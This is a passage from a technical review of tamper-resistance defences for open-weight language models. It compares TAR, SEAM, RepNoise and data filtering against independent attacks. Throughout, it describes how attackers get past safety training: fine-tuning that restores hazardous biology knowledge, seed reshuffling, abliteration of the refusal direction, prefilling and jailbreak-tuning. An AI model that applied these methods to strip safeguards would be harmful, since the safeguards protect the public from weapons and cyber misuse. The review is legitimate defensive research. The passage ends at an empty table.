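3. Add up the gradients of these measurements.
4. Apply the total to the original weights, together with a gradient that preserves performance on permitted text.

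The full objective is

$$\min_\theta\; \lambda_{TR}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[L_{TR}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[L_{LM}(\theta, x) + \|h_\theta(x) - h_{\theta_0}(x)\|^2\big]$$

$L_{TR}$ is the measurement in step 2. In the second part, $x$ is permitted text and $L_{LM}$ is the ordinary error in predicting it. The last term keeps the activations, $h$, close to their values at the end of the unlearning stage ($\theta_0$). For biology, $\lambda_{TR}$ was 4 and $\lambda_{\text{retain}}$ was 1.

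Measuring at many points lets one run of 64 steps replace a set of shorter attacks. Protecting one model still takes 48,000 simulated steps. Tamirisa and colleagues used eight A100 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and had to move part of the outer loop's data to ordinary memory while the simulated attacks ran.

The simulated biology attackers used two learning rates and three kinds of data: biology passages from a large public text collection, synthetic biology questions and answers, and ordinary text followed by biology. A language model labelled 7,558 passages from the public collection as cellular biology, and another 42,426 served as permitted text. The hazardous cybersecurity data was about 18,000 write-ups of hacking contests, and the chemistry data was private.

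### What had to change from MLAC

MLAC took 50,000 rounds to protect BERT-tiny. Protecting an eight-billion-parameter model required a method that works in far fewer rounds, and Tamirisa and colleagues found that MLAC's loss function was the main obstacle.

When Tamirisa and colleagues tried to raise the attacker's error in a language model, as MLAC does, training diverged. Capping the error stopped the divergence, but the model learned to make the error very high during the first few steps of the attack, and the simulated attacker then recovered.

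TAR maximises entropy instead, which measures how evenly the model spreads its predictions. Entropy is highest when every token is equally likely, so the loss is bounded. For Llama 3's vocabulary, the maximum entropy is $\ln 128{,}256$, or about 11.8. By the end of protective training, entropy stayed near this maximum through all 64 steps of the simulated attack. Because TAR pushes predictions towards uniform, it also doesn't need MLAC's guard against swapped labels.

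SOPHON, which appeared at about the same time as TAR, also replaced the attacker's loss with a different one in the outer loop, although Tamirisa and colleagues present this change as new. One version of SOPHON even pushes predictions towards a uniform distribution, as TAR does. For language models, TAR adds the unlearning stage, the term that preserves activations, and the engineering that makes long simulated attacks practical.

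To compare the methods, Tamirisa and colleagues adapted MLAC and SOPHON to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and also tested RMU, an unlearning method introduced with WMDP. The table gives percent accuracy on WMDP before fine-tuning attacks and the average accuracy after them.

| Method | Biology | Chemistry | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (not attacked) | 70.5 | 47.8 | 46.4 |
| RMU | 31.2 → 64.9 | 27.5 → 46.0 | 29.5 → 42.2 |
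| MLAC, adapted | 31.2 → 50.6 | 29.9 → 33.6 | 26.6 → 35.1 |
| SOPHON, adapted | 24.0 → 28.3 | 26.2 → 26.1 | 24.6 → 30.4 |
| TAR | 28.1 → 35.2 | 28.4 → 27.1 | 23.6 → 28.6 |

The adapted SOPHON had the lowest biology score after attack, but only because the model no longer worked. It also scored near chance on general knowledge. The adapted MLAC did better than RMU, so the nested loops help even with MLAC's loss. Other researchers might have got better results from both older methods, although Tamirisa and colleagues say they tuned SOPHON heavily.

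### How well TAR withstood attacks on knowledge

The averages in the table cover 26 attacks for biology and 24 for each of the other subjects, with three runs of each. Every attack lasted 500 steps, about eight times as long as the simulated ones. The attacks varied the optimiser, learning rate, batch size and data, and two in each subject used LoRA. TAR kept accuracy close to guessing in nearly all of them, but it also reduced general ability, which a later section covers.

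An average favors the defense here, since a real attacker would keep the best result. Most of the biology attacks also resembled those simulated during training. Twenty of the 26 used the same collection of biology passages as one of the simulated attackers, and only two used the hazardous biology text that the defender had never trained on. Tamirisa and colleagues report that protection varied against LoRA and against some learning rates outside the range simulated during training.

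In one experiment, TAR resisted an attack much better after rehearsing attacks of the same kind. The attack, which mixed a phase of ordinary text with a phase of biology, had broken earlier versions of TAR. When the rehearsals left out this kind of attack, it raised biology accuracy to 58.7%, and the average over all 26 attacks was 44.9%. When the rehearsals included it, the figures were 29.7% and 35.2%. Tamirisa and colleagues take this as evidence that developers can patch weaknesses as they find them, though developers can do so only before they release the model.

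Lengthening the simulated attack from 8 steps to 64 also lengthened the period in which a real attacker made no progress. In one attack of 1,000 steps, the error on biology text never fell below 7, which means that the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of less than one in a thousand. The model had evidently become unable to learn from that kind of text at all, since much of any biology text is ordinary English and ignorance of biology can't explain an error that large. This fits another observation, that when TAR kept hazardous knowledge suppressed, the attacked model's general knowledge was also poor.

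These figures are from a corrected version of the paper. In the first release, the permitted data contained some of the hazardous material, and a bug caused the test attacks to reuse data orderings from the protection training. After the correction, protection was consistent for 500 steps, but in attacks of 1,000 steps it varied with the data ordering.

### TAR on refusals

In a separate experiment, Tamirisa and colleagues tried to preserve a model's refusals. The simulated attacker trained the model on harmful answers, and the outer loop used direct preference optimisation, a loss that trains the model to favour refusals over harmful answers. The protective training ran for 100 rounds instead of 750.

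In five test attacks, the researchers fine-tuned each model for ten passes over 541 conversations in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. They measured how often prompts from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests and jailbreaks, got a harmful response. After the attacks, the rate of harmful responses averaged 72.5% for the ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 63.9% for the TAR version. Before any attack, the TAR version was easier to jailbreak, with a rate of 31.4% compared with 14.7% for the ordinary model.

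This result is much weaker than the one on WMDP. The experiments differed in too many ways to isolate the cause, but an attacker who only wants to remove refusals has less to teach the model. Entropy is also unsuitable as a loss for refusals, since the model has to refuse harmful requests coherently.

### SEAM: making harmful training backfire

*Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) takes the idea of a self-destructing model from Henderson and colleagues but changes how it works. MLAC and TAR are meant to keep an attacker from successfully training the model to do a harmful task. The paper's method, SEAM, instead lets harmful training change the model, but arranges the weights so that the change ruins the model.

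Let $g_a$ be the gradient of the error on harmful examples and $g_b$ the gradient on harmless ones. An attacker's step with learning rate $\eta$ moves the weights by $-\eta g_a$. For a small step, the error on harmless examples becomes

$$L_b(\theta - \eta g_a) \approx L_b(\theta) - \eta\, g_a \cdot g_b$$

Harmful training also improves the model's general ability if the two gradients point in similar directions, which makes $g_a \cdot g_b$ positive, and reduces it if they point in opposite directions, which makes the product negative. For example, if both gradients have length 1, $\eta$ is 0.01 and the cosine of the angle between them is −0.8, one step of harmful training raises the harmless error by 0.008.

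SEAM trains the gradients to oppose each other. Its loss is

$$L = L_{ul} + \alpha\, L_{up} + \beta\, \cos(g_a, g_b)$$

$L_{ul}$ raises the error on harmful answers layer by layer, as in RepNoise, so that an attacker needs more steps and damages the model more in taking them. $L_{up}$ is the error in predicting refusals to the same questions. The cosine term is new. Kuo and colleagues point out that SEAM, unlike TAR, has no term that directly preserves performance on harmless text. Wang, Zhu and Wang found that training on refusals preserved the model's abilities better.

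Minimising a cosine between gradients involves the Hessian, whose effect SEAM estimates by comparing gradients at two nearby points. For any direction $v$ and a small distance $\epsilon$,

$$Hv \approx \frac{g(\theta + \epsilon v) - g(\theta)}{\epsilon}$$

Each update therefore needs $g_a$ and $g_b$ at the current weights and again at slightly shifted ones. A smaller $\epsilon$ reduces the error of the estimate, but rounding becomes a problem if $\epsilon$ is tiny. A value of 0.001 worked, while 0.000001 and values of 0.01 or more either damaged the model or weakened the effect.

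The defender needs about 4,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs from BeaverTails, refusals to the same questions, and 4,000 examples from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions. Wang, Zhu and Wang generated the refusals with GPT-4o. Training lasts only 500 steps of eight examples each. The cosine term roughly triples the training time.

### What SEAM's developers found

The standard attack trained Llama-2-7B on 1,000 BeaverTails examples for 250 steps. SEAM had the lowest harmfulness scores of the defences compared, which included RepNoise and TAR. At the highest learning rate, the protected model's average score on four general benchmarks fell from about 51% before the attack to below 30%. Wang, Zhu and Wang report similar behaviour in four other Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Without the cosine term, attacks left the general scores almost unchanged, so the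 term seems to cause the drop.

In a harder test, the defender used seven of the BeaverTails categories and the attacker used the other seven. The table gives harmfulness scores and average benchmark scores, both in percent.

| Attack's learning rate | Unprotected: harmfulness | Unprotected: benchmarks | SEAM: harmfulness | SEAM: benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before attack | 5.0 | 51.6 | 3.8 | 50.9 |
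| $2 \times 10^{-5}$ | 27.1 | 51.9 | 11.7 | 49.7 |
| $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | 78.5 | 50.2 | 1.5 | 47.7 |
| $8 \times 10^{-5}$ | 79.2 | 49.1 | 0.0 | 37.3 |
| $1 \times 10^{-4}$ | 79.6 | 48.8 | 0.0 | 33.7 |
| $2 \times 10^{-4}$ | 77.5 | 48.9 | 0.0 | 26.6 |

Wang, Zhu and Wang elsewhere count a model as compromised if its harmfulness exceeds 10% while its benchmark average stays above 30%. The mildest attack in this table just meets that definition, with harmfulness of 11.7% and a benchmark average of 49.7%. That harmfulness is low, but an attacker could keep training at the same learning rate or try a slightly higher one.

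An attacker who ruins the model also loses very little. Wang, Zhu and Wang found the damage extremely hard to repair, but the attacker can start again from the original download with different settings. Self-destruction therefore protects a model only if fine-tuning it under every choice of settings either breaks it or fails to make it harmful.

The most natural way to get around SEAM is to train on harmless text alongside harmful text, so that the model keeps its general ability. Wang, Zhu and Wang tried this by mixing BeaverTails examples into Alpaca data. With 20% harmful examples, the harmfulness score reached 76.6% for the unprotected model and 9.5% for the SEAM model, whose benchmark average stayed at 50.8%. SEAM resisted this attack without destroying the model, so much of the protection may have come from the terms that suppress harmful answers and reinforce refusals. They report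 that SEAM also resisted attacks that added a harmless objective to the loss or random noise to the gradients. They leave to future work both tests on very large models and attacks designed specifically to learn one harmful task while preserving the model's other capabilities.

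## Independent tests on hazardous knowledge

TAR's developers reported that it kept accuracy on hazardous biology questions near the level of guessing in nearly every attack they tried, but they chose the attacks themselves. Developers tend to test a defence against the attacks they had in mind while building it, so tests by others better predict how it would fare after release. Outside researchers have run several such tests since 2024, and none of these researchers found a change to the weights that keeps hazardous knowledge from an attacker who can vary the training settings, although some methods slow the attacker down.

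### Running the same attack again

The first warning came from Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They tested the released versions of RepNoise and TAR, mostly using the kinds of fine-tuning that the developers said their methods resisted. Coauthor Peter Henderson had earlier proposed task blocking, so the criticism came partly from a proponent of the idea.

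In their simplest test, Qi and colleagues varied only the order of the attacker's examples, which RepNoise's developers had always kept the same. They ran each attack five times, shuffling the examples with a different random seed (the number that determines the order) each time. At two of the three learning rates, the most successful run left the protected model almost as harmful as the unprotected one. The RepNoise figures fell within the range of the five runs. The developers had reported their result correctly, but it came from a single run, and results varied widely between runs.

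Qi and colleagues then reran three of the attacks on TAR five times each, using its developers' code. The developers had reported that two of these attacks had no effect and that the third raised accuracy on the WMDP biology questions to about 45%. In the reruns, each attack raised accuracy above 60% at least once, not far below the original model's score.

If an attack works one time in five, someone who tries it ten times has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. A defence that stops most attempts can therefore still fail against nearly anyone who keeps trying.

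Nguyen and colleagues ran into the same problem in November 2026 when they compared RepNoise with their own method, BECON. After a long attack, the RepNoise model's share of harmful answers was 15.7%, 44.4% and 36.9% with three different seeds, while BECON's figures stayed between 24.6% and 27.5%. RepNoise had looked better than BECON in the main comparison only because that comparison used the seed that gave 15.7%.

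Qi and colleagues also repeated the attacks using Hugging Face's widely used training program instead of the developers' custom code. Hugging Face is a company that hosts open models. With its program, the attacks worked more often and their results varied less, and the model protected with RepNoise was about as vulnerable as the ordinary Llama model.

### What TAR and RepNoise left in place

Qi and colleagues also examined why TAR resists some attacks. In those cases, the model's error rose sharply during the first few training steps because the gradients were enormous, and they suspect that the resulting updates broke the model. When they made the start of training gentler, a routine precaution against instability, the jump mostly disappeared, the error fell smoothly towards zero, and accuracy on the biology questions largely recovered in every run. TAR's protection therefore seems to depend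 on instability at the very start of training. SpecDef creates a similar instability on purpose.

A test with harmless data also suggests that the knowledge was still there, since training on unrelated text shouldn't bring back knowledge that a model has really lost. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the TAR model only on text that it was supposed to retain, its score on the biology questions largely recovered. This text may not have been entirely harmless, because the permitted data in the first release from Tamirisa and colleagues contained some of the hazardous material. That problem doesn't affect the result for RepNoise, where fine-tuning on just 100 harmless examples brought back much of the model's willingness and ability to answer harmful questions.

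An attacker could get hazardous knowledge from an early release of TAR without fine-tuning it. The model scored about 25% on the biology questions in the standard format, which compares the probabilities of the letters A to D. It scored above 45% when Qi and colleagues asked the same questions in Llama 3's normal chat format and read the answer from the full reply. The second release doesn't have this weakness, but the result suggests that a low WMDP score isn't reliable evidence that a model lacks hazardous knowledge, because a model can lose the ability to answer with a letter and still have the knowledge.

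The claims for TAR have become narrower. Qi and colleagues quote an early claim that it resists 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, while Tamirisa and colleagues claim resistance to "hundreds of steps" in their published abstract. Qi and colleagues would like developers to state such limits from the start, and compare the problem to rating safes. One standard certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes, but does not cover longer attacks or explosives.

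### Nine defences at several learning rates

The relearning test in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* is the closest thing to such a rating for hazardous knowledge. It covers ten earlier defences. One filters the training data (discussed in the next section), and the other nine change the weights of a finished model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Besides TAR and RepNoise, these nine are mostly unlearning methods, including RMU from the WMDP paper. The attacker fine-tunes on some of the WMDP biology questions until accuracy on the others passes 60%.

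The table gives averages over three runs. If a model never reached 60%, the entry is its accuracy after 510 steps, which was evidently the length of the run.

| Method | Accuracy before attack (%) | Steps to 60% at the lowest learning rate | Fewest steps at any learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 48.2 | 93 | 10 |
| ELM | 20.4 | 120 | 20 |
| RMU | 25.9 | not reached (55.8%) | 23 |
| RR | 25.1 | 300 | 23 |
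| RepNoise | 32.5 | not reached (46.8%) | 30 |
| SimNPO | 33.7 | not reached (49.9%) | 30 |
| NPO | 28.2 | not reached (50.6%) | 40 |
| NPO-SAM | 27.5 | not reached (45.6%) | 43 |
| GradDiff | 22.7 | not reached (44.4%) | 50 |
| TAR | 29.0 | not reached (30.7%) | 66 |

At the lowest learning rate, seven of the nine defences appear to work, and TAR appears to work almost perfectly, but every one of them fails within 66 steps at higher rates. The low-rate results are little evidence of security, because an attacker can choose a higher rate.

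TAR is still the best of the nine, since an attacker has to train it six or seven times as long as the unprotected model. But that is only 66 steps, which is a very short training run.

Some of this recovery probably isn't relearning. The unprotected model went from 48% to 60% in ten steps, too few to teach it much biology. Tamirisa and colleagues measured 70.5% for the closely related Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so the unprotected model probably knew more than its starting score suggests and only had to learn the test's answer format. The protected models may have gained from the same effect, which would make the test a worse measure of how fast a model learns biology. But it wouldn't mean the defences worked. A model can't learn that much biology in a few dozen steps either, so most of the knowledge must have survived the protection.

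The test isn't fully independent, because the paper's first author, Domenic Rosati, also led the work on RepNoise, and the paper presents SpecDef as an improvement on the methods in the table. SpecDef did better, but its own developers ran the test, and they also proved that an attacker can undo it.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reviewed the wider literature and found a similar gap between claims and tests. Developers often report that a defence survives training on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but other researchers have confirmed resistance to several hundred training steps at most. Methods that last longer than one round of attack tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

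### TamperBench

The relearning test used one family of attack on one base model. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is much broader, running nine attacks on each model, though it measures whether a model refuses harmful requests rather than whether it has hazardous knowledge. Two of the attacks fine-tune the model on harmless data, as an ordinary user might. Six fine-tune it on harmful data in different ways, and one interferes with the model's internal activity while it is running.

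For each pairing of a model and an attack, software searches for effective settings over 40 trials. Among the trials that lower the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by no more than a tenth, it keeps the one that produces the most harmful answers. Harmfulness runs from 0 to 1 and depends on whether the model complies and how specific and convincing its answer is. Without the MMLU-Pro limit, the search tends to select broken models, which comply with harmful requests but probably can't help much with them. In one case it chose a version of Qwen3-8B whose MMLU-Pro score had dropped from 59% to 18%.

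Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open models with up to 8 billion weights, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with an added defence. Every model scored above 0.74 under its worst attack. The most effective attack on average was a form of "jailbreak-tuning", which combines harmful fine-tuning with prompts meant to get around refusals. It averaged 0.84 and was the worst attack for 14 of the 21 models. Harmful fine-tuning alone was close behind, at 0.82 when it changed all the weights and 0.81 with LoRA, so an attacker loses little by using LoRA, which needs less compute.

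The ordinary models with 7 or 8 billion weights had worst scores between 0.86 and 0.90. TAR lowered the worst score for Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 0.12, more than the other defences, but it also cut the model's MMLU-Pro score from about 45% to about 18% before any attack. Another defence, CRL, kept that score intact. It made the model somewhat safer after harmless fine-tuning (0.26, compared with 0.35 without it) but had almost no effect on deliberate attacks.

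Those five models came from the defences' own developers. Hossain and colleagues also built 21 more by applying seven defences to each of three models, and none of these withstood the attacks either. TAR lowered the average harmfulness of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.85 to 0.79 but did not lower it for the other two models.

The defences did better against a much weaker attack, which was limited to a short training run on data that was 98% harmless. Once tuned, a defence called Booster cut harmfulness on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength LoRA attack, every version of the defences compared still scored at least 0.82 for harmfulness. These methods might therefore help a company that runs a fine-tuning service, or a user who weakens a model's safeguards by accident, but they don't stop someone who has the weights and wants a harmful model.

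### Attacks without training

In May 2026 Kuo and colleagues tested SEAM and TAR against attackers who don't train the model. One attack, abliteration, relies on an earlier finding that a chat model's refusals depend largely on a single direction in its internal activity. The attacker estimates this direction and removes it from the weights with a small edit. In the other attack, prefilling, the attacker writes the first few words of a compliant answer and lets the model continue.

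On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, prefilling usually raised the share of harmful answers by only a few percentage points. Abliteration raised it far more. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests each model answered before and after abliteration, for three sets of requests.

| Requests | No protection | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13 → 85 | 2 → 73 | 5 → 26 |
| AdvBench | 5 → 97 | 0 → 96 | 4 → 62 |
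| HarmBench | 7 → 97 | 1 → 93 | 29 → 33 |

SEAM, which arranges the weights so that harmful training ruins the model, offers almost no protection when there is no such training. TAR appears to do better, but its figures are unreliable. Elsewhere in the paper, what seems to be the same search gives 68% on AdvBench and 77% on HarmBench, and a separate comparison on BeaverTails gives 83%.

The figures also count a request as answered if any of 96 differently edited models answered it, which assumes an attacker willing to try them all. An attacker who tried some other requests first and then settled on one edit still got harmful answers from SEAM 58% of the time on BeaverTails and 84% on AdvBench, but only 8% on HarmBench.

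Kuo and colleagues attribute these failures to both defences assuming that an attacker has to teach the model to be harmful, when removing its refusals is often enough. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) similarly argues that tamper resistance requires more than resistance to harmful fine-tuning, because users who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal activity with far fewer resources than fine-tuning takes.

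As a remedy, Kuo and colleagues propose extra training called abliteration-resistant tuning (ART). In each round, the defender applies the edit to the model and then changes the original weights so that the edited version becomes worse at producing harmful answers. This again simulates an attacker, but one who edits the model instead of fine-tuning it. Adding ART to TAR lowered the success rate of abliteration on Llama-3.1-8B from 83% to 67%, and that of fine-tuning from 50% to 43%. ART alone lowered the success rate of abliteration to 65% but gave no protection against fine-tuning. Training against each known attack in turn seems to give partial protection against that attack and little against the others, as it did for image generators.

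These experiments used the version of TAR that protects refusals. Removing refusals can't supply knowledge that a model lacks, so if a model's virology knowledge had really been removed, abliteration would not make it more useful to an attacker. But Qi and colleagues' results suggest that methods meant to remove knowledge have mostly hidden it.

### Larger models

The outside tests of hazardous knowledge all used models with about 8 billion weights. Amazon's open model Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, has 1.1 trillion, nearly 140 times as many, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026). A defence tested at 8 billion weights may behave quite differently at that scale. Developers now release models whose abilities come close to those of the leading closed ones. Amazon (2026) reports that Ergo solved 74.2% of the tasks in DeepSWE, a coding test, against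 71.3% for Anthropic's closed model Opus 5.5, but was 20 points behind Opus 5.5 on a set of software tasks that Amazon had kept private.

The evidence suggests that refusals are no easier to protect in larger models. Hossain and colleagues ran a smaller set of tests on two larger models. After harmful LoRA training, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 for harmfulness and Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for the 8-billion-weight models in the same families. The larger models may have scored higher because they give better answers once they stop refusing.

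There is no comparable evidence for hazardous knowledge, and the effect of size could go either way. Each training step takes more compute on a larger model, for both defender and attacker. But TAR's tens of thousands of simulated steps would take far more compute than an attack, which needs fewer steps and can use LoRA. A larger model also starts with more knowledge, so the defender has more to suppress. These considerations favour the attacker, but nobody outside a defence's own team has reported testing them on a model of Ergo's size.

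### From test scores to usable capability

When an attacked model gets back to 60% on WMDP, the restriction has failed to stop it from answering hazardous questions, but it is harder to say whether the attacker has gained anything dangerous. The best evidence comes from OpenAI, which tried to make its open model gpt-oss as dangerous as possible before releasing it in August 2025.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, imagined an attacker with expert staff, specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but unable to train such a model from scratch. They worked on the larger version of gpt-oss, which has about 120 billion weights. For biology, they combined reinforcement learning with web browsing and a mix of datasets that included the WMDP questions on biology and chemistry.

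The altered model did better than human experts on one test of written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, from the initial idea to release. The experts scored about 20%, while the original model refused the questions and scored zero. The altered model remained well below the experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though Wallace and colleagues had built a dataset specifically to improve that skill.

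The altered model therefore had plenty of knowledge about weapons but lacked the practical skill to get an experiment working. None of the outside tests of TAR and the other defences checked whether the attacked model could troubleshoot an experiment. Taking much comfort from the gap between knowledge and skill would be risky in late 2026, because Wallace and colleagues found it in a model from August 2025 and open models have improved greatly since then.

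For cybersecurity, they relied mainly on reinforcement learning because training on examples of successful solutions had helped very little. TAR, RepNoise and SEAM target supervised fine-tuning, and the outside tests of defences didn't include reinforcement learning either. If a well-funded attacker would also prefer reinforcement learning, which neither the defenders nor the evaluators have tried, the existing results could overstate how much protection remains.

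### What developers test before release

OpenAI's exercise measured how dangerous the model could become, not how well a restriction held, and it is an example of a serious test before release. Wallace and colleagues first used reinforcement learning to remove the model's refusals, which cut the refusal rate on unsafe requests to nearly zero and left scores on general benchmarks about the same. They then trained separate versions for biology and for hacking.

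The altered gpt-oss was compared with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model rated "High" could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. On OpenAI's biology tests, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and lost on the others. In hacking, training on 264 security puzzles made no clear difference, and no version could break into the simulated networks without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor use of time and tools, rather than a lack of security knowledge.

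OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with open models already available for download, and concluded that it added little to the risk. The comparison was cautious in one respect, because the other models did not get the same harmful training and would probably have scored higher with it. But Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that if models are only compared with existing ones, a series of releases, each slightly more dangerous than the last, could reach a critical level without any of them standing out. They therefore argue for considering absolute risk too, and call for new methods "to prevent users from tuning the model towards certain tasks", citing TAR and task blocking as examples.

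Few developers have reported anything similar. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of the most downloaded language model released in 2025 by each of ten leading organisations, based on download figures from that October. The models included Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma 3. Only gpt-oss came with a report of tests against tampering. None of the ten documents mentioned training for tamper resistance, and neither did the documentation of the image and video generators that people most often use for deepfakes. Casper and colleagues point out that developers may do such work without publishing it. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* similarly found no public sign that developers of open models test comprehensively for what happens once someone removes the safeguards, and noted that Meta generally doesn't publish numerical estimates of its Llama models' dangerous capabilities.

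The survey predates the open models of late 2026, such as Ergo, Mistral Large 4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, so it can't cover how their developers tested them. Amazon says a main reason for releasing Ergo's weights is to let people customise the model with their own data, so the question of what else they could train it to do is especially relevant.

Developers may also have little reason to adopt existing methods. Casper and colleagues estimate that even an attack of thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. A defence that multiplies the attacker's training time by seven, as TAR did in the relearning test, would then add perhaps a few hundred dollars. Data might cost the attacker more, since OpenAI needed expert help to assemble its biology collection. However, Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether obtaining harmful training data is a meaningful obstacle.

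## Leaving hazardous knowledge out of the training data

The defences tested in the last section all start with a model that already knows the hazardous material and try to block access to that knowledge. A developer could instead remove documents about the material before pre-training, so that the model never learns it. An attacker would then have to teach the model the material rather than recover existing knowledge.

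In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues tested this on language models with 6.9 billion weights, which they trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text.

### Filtering 500 million documents

Training used about 410 million web pages, then 89 million documents with more science and instructions in a shorter final phase. Having a language model read all of this text would take a lot of computing power, so the filter works in two stages. The first searches each document for 6,178 technical terms, such as "filoviruses" and "viral assembly", which a language model had extracted from papers related to the WMDP biology questions. More than 90% of documents contain fewer than two of these terms, and the filter keeps them without further checks, which takes almost no computing power. In the second stage, a small classifier reads the remaining documents and removes those it rates as hazardous.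 The whole filter used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

Filtering with the word list alone would remove many harmless documents. On a labelled test set, it caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous.

O'Brien and colleagues focused on two filtered models. For the strong filter, they used only the word list and deleted everything it flagged, which was 8.4% of the web pages and 9.4% of the final-phase documents. For the weak filter, they treated the web pages the same way but kept flagged final-phase documents that the classifier cleared, which reduced the share removed in that phase to 5.0%. The table gives percentage scores before any attack.

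| Model | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, completion | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |

The multiple-choice column covers the 868 WMDP biology questions that models can't reliably answer from the choices alone. In the completion test, the model rates each answer without seeing the others, so it can't compare them. Guessing gives 25% on both tests. The filtered models scored close to that on completion but higher on multiple choice, so they probably kept some biology knowledge or some skill at eliminating wrong answers. General ability, measured as an average over four benchmarks, barely fell.

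### Why missing knowledge is harder to recover

O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models by fine-tuning them for two passes over 24,453 of the papers the filter was designed to exclude. This took about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, far more than most tests of tamper resistance use. The filtered models' scores rose but stayed well below the unfiltered model's.

For comparison, they protected the unfiltered model with circuit breaking, which trains a model so that its internal activity on hazardous text is unrelated to what it was before. Circuit breaking lowered the multiple-choice score more than filtering did before any attack, but the filtered models resisted fine-tuning better.

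In the most informative comparison, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on harmless Wikipedia articles. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' biology scores did not change. Training on harmless data can restore suppressed knowledge, as Qi and colleagues found with TAR and RepNoise, but it can't supply facts that a model never learned.

The filtered model kept its grammar, its general science and its ability to learn from text, so an attacker doesn't have to train one from scratch. The attack used 305 million tokens, about one 1,800th of the pre-training total. Stephen Casper, a co-author, therefore made too strong a claim when he said in a University of Oxford announcement (2025) that the model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even with further training.

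### A faster attack

The attacks in *Deep Ignorance* used a single learning rate, $2 \times 10^{-5}$. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* includes the strongly filtered model in its relearning test, which uses rates below and above that one. The model started at 40.8% on the biology questions. At a rate of $10^{-5}$ it reached only 47.6% after 510 steps, but at $3 \times 10^{-5}$ it passed 60% in about 126 steps.

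That is still about twice as long as TAR lasted. However, the other defences in the test all protected Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the filtered model has a different base, which learns little at learning rates below $10^{-5}$. The test did not include an unfiltered version of the filtered model, so it can't show how much of the delay came from filtering.

As with the other models, some of the gain probably came from getting better at the test itself. If the filtered model learned to answer all 405 questions that models can guess from the choices, and stayed at its original level on the rest, it would score about 55%, which would account for roughly two thirds of the rise. Even the unfiltered model, which was trained on the hazardous papers, scored only 52.8% on the full set before any attack.

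### Zero information and one training step

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They ask whether removing all the hazardous information is enough for a developer to conclude that an attacker will need many training steps.

The mutual information $I(D_H; \Theta)$ measures how much the weights $\Theta$ reveal about a harmful dataset $D_H$. It is zero if a filter removes the whole dataset and nothing else in training depends on it. A guarantee would use the mutual information to calculate a minimum number of steps that every attack must take. A small counterexample rules out any useful guarantee of this kind.

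Let the input $x$ be either 1 or −1, let the correct answer be $x$ itself, and let the model predict $a x$. The developer releases it with $a = 0$, so it always outputs zero and reveals nothing about the answer. Its loss is

$$L(a) = \tfrac{1}{2}(a - 1)^2$$

The slope at $a = 0$ is −1, so one step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 gives $a = 1$, and the model is perfect. Before that step, the model had no information about the task, but its input contained everything required to perform it. The absence of information about a task therefore guarantees only that the model needs at least one training step to learn it.

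The same applies to a filtered language model to some extent. $I(D_H; \Theta)$ measures dependence on one collection of documents, not how much the model has learned about the subject from permitted text or how well its general knowledge prepares it to learn the rest.

A model can also keep information and still be slow to relearn it. In another example, the model is a single number $\theta$ that learns one harmful label, $y = 1$ or $y = -1$, and then trains on harmless examples that pull it back towards zero. With a learning rate of 0.1, the harmful example moves $\theta$ to $0.1y$, and 50 harmless ones shrink it to about $0.0005y$. The model's output is then almost zero, but the sign of $\theta$ still gives the label exactly. An attacker would have to move $\theta$ further than if the harmful example had come last, although the weights hold the same information in both cases. In tests on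 a 160-million-parameter language model, relearning also tended to take longer when the material had appeared earlier in training.

### Rescaling the filtered model

Rosati and colleagues also tested the models from *Deep Ignorance*. They multiplied the query weights in each attention layer by a factor $\alpha$ and divided the key weights by it, the same kind of rescaling that Li and colleagues used in their attack on image generators. This does not change the model's outputs or the information in it. With plain gradient descent, however, a factor of 8 makes updates to the key weights 64 times as effective and updates to the query weights 1/64 as effective.

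They fine-tuned each model for 293 steps on 1,173 WMDP biology questions and tested it on the other 100. The table gives averages over three runs, except for the step counts, which are medians.

| Model | Scaling factor | Steps to 60% on training questions | Final accuracy, training questions (%) | Final accuracy, other questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
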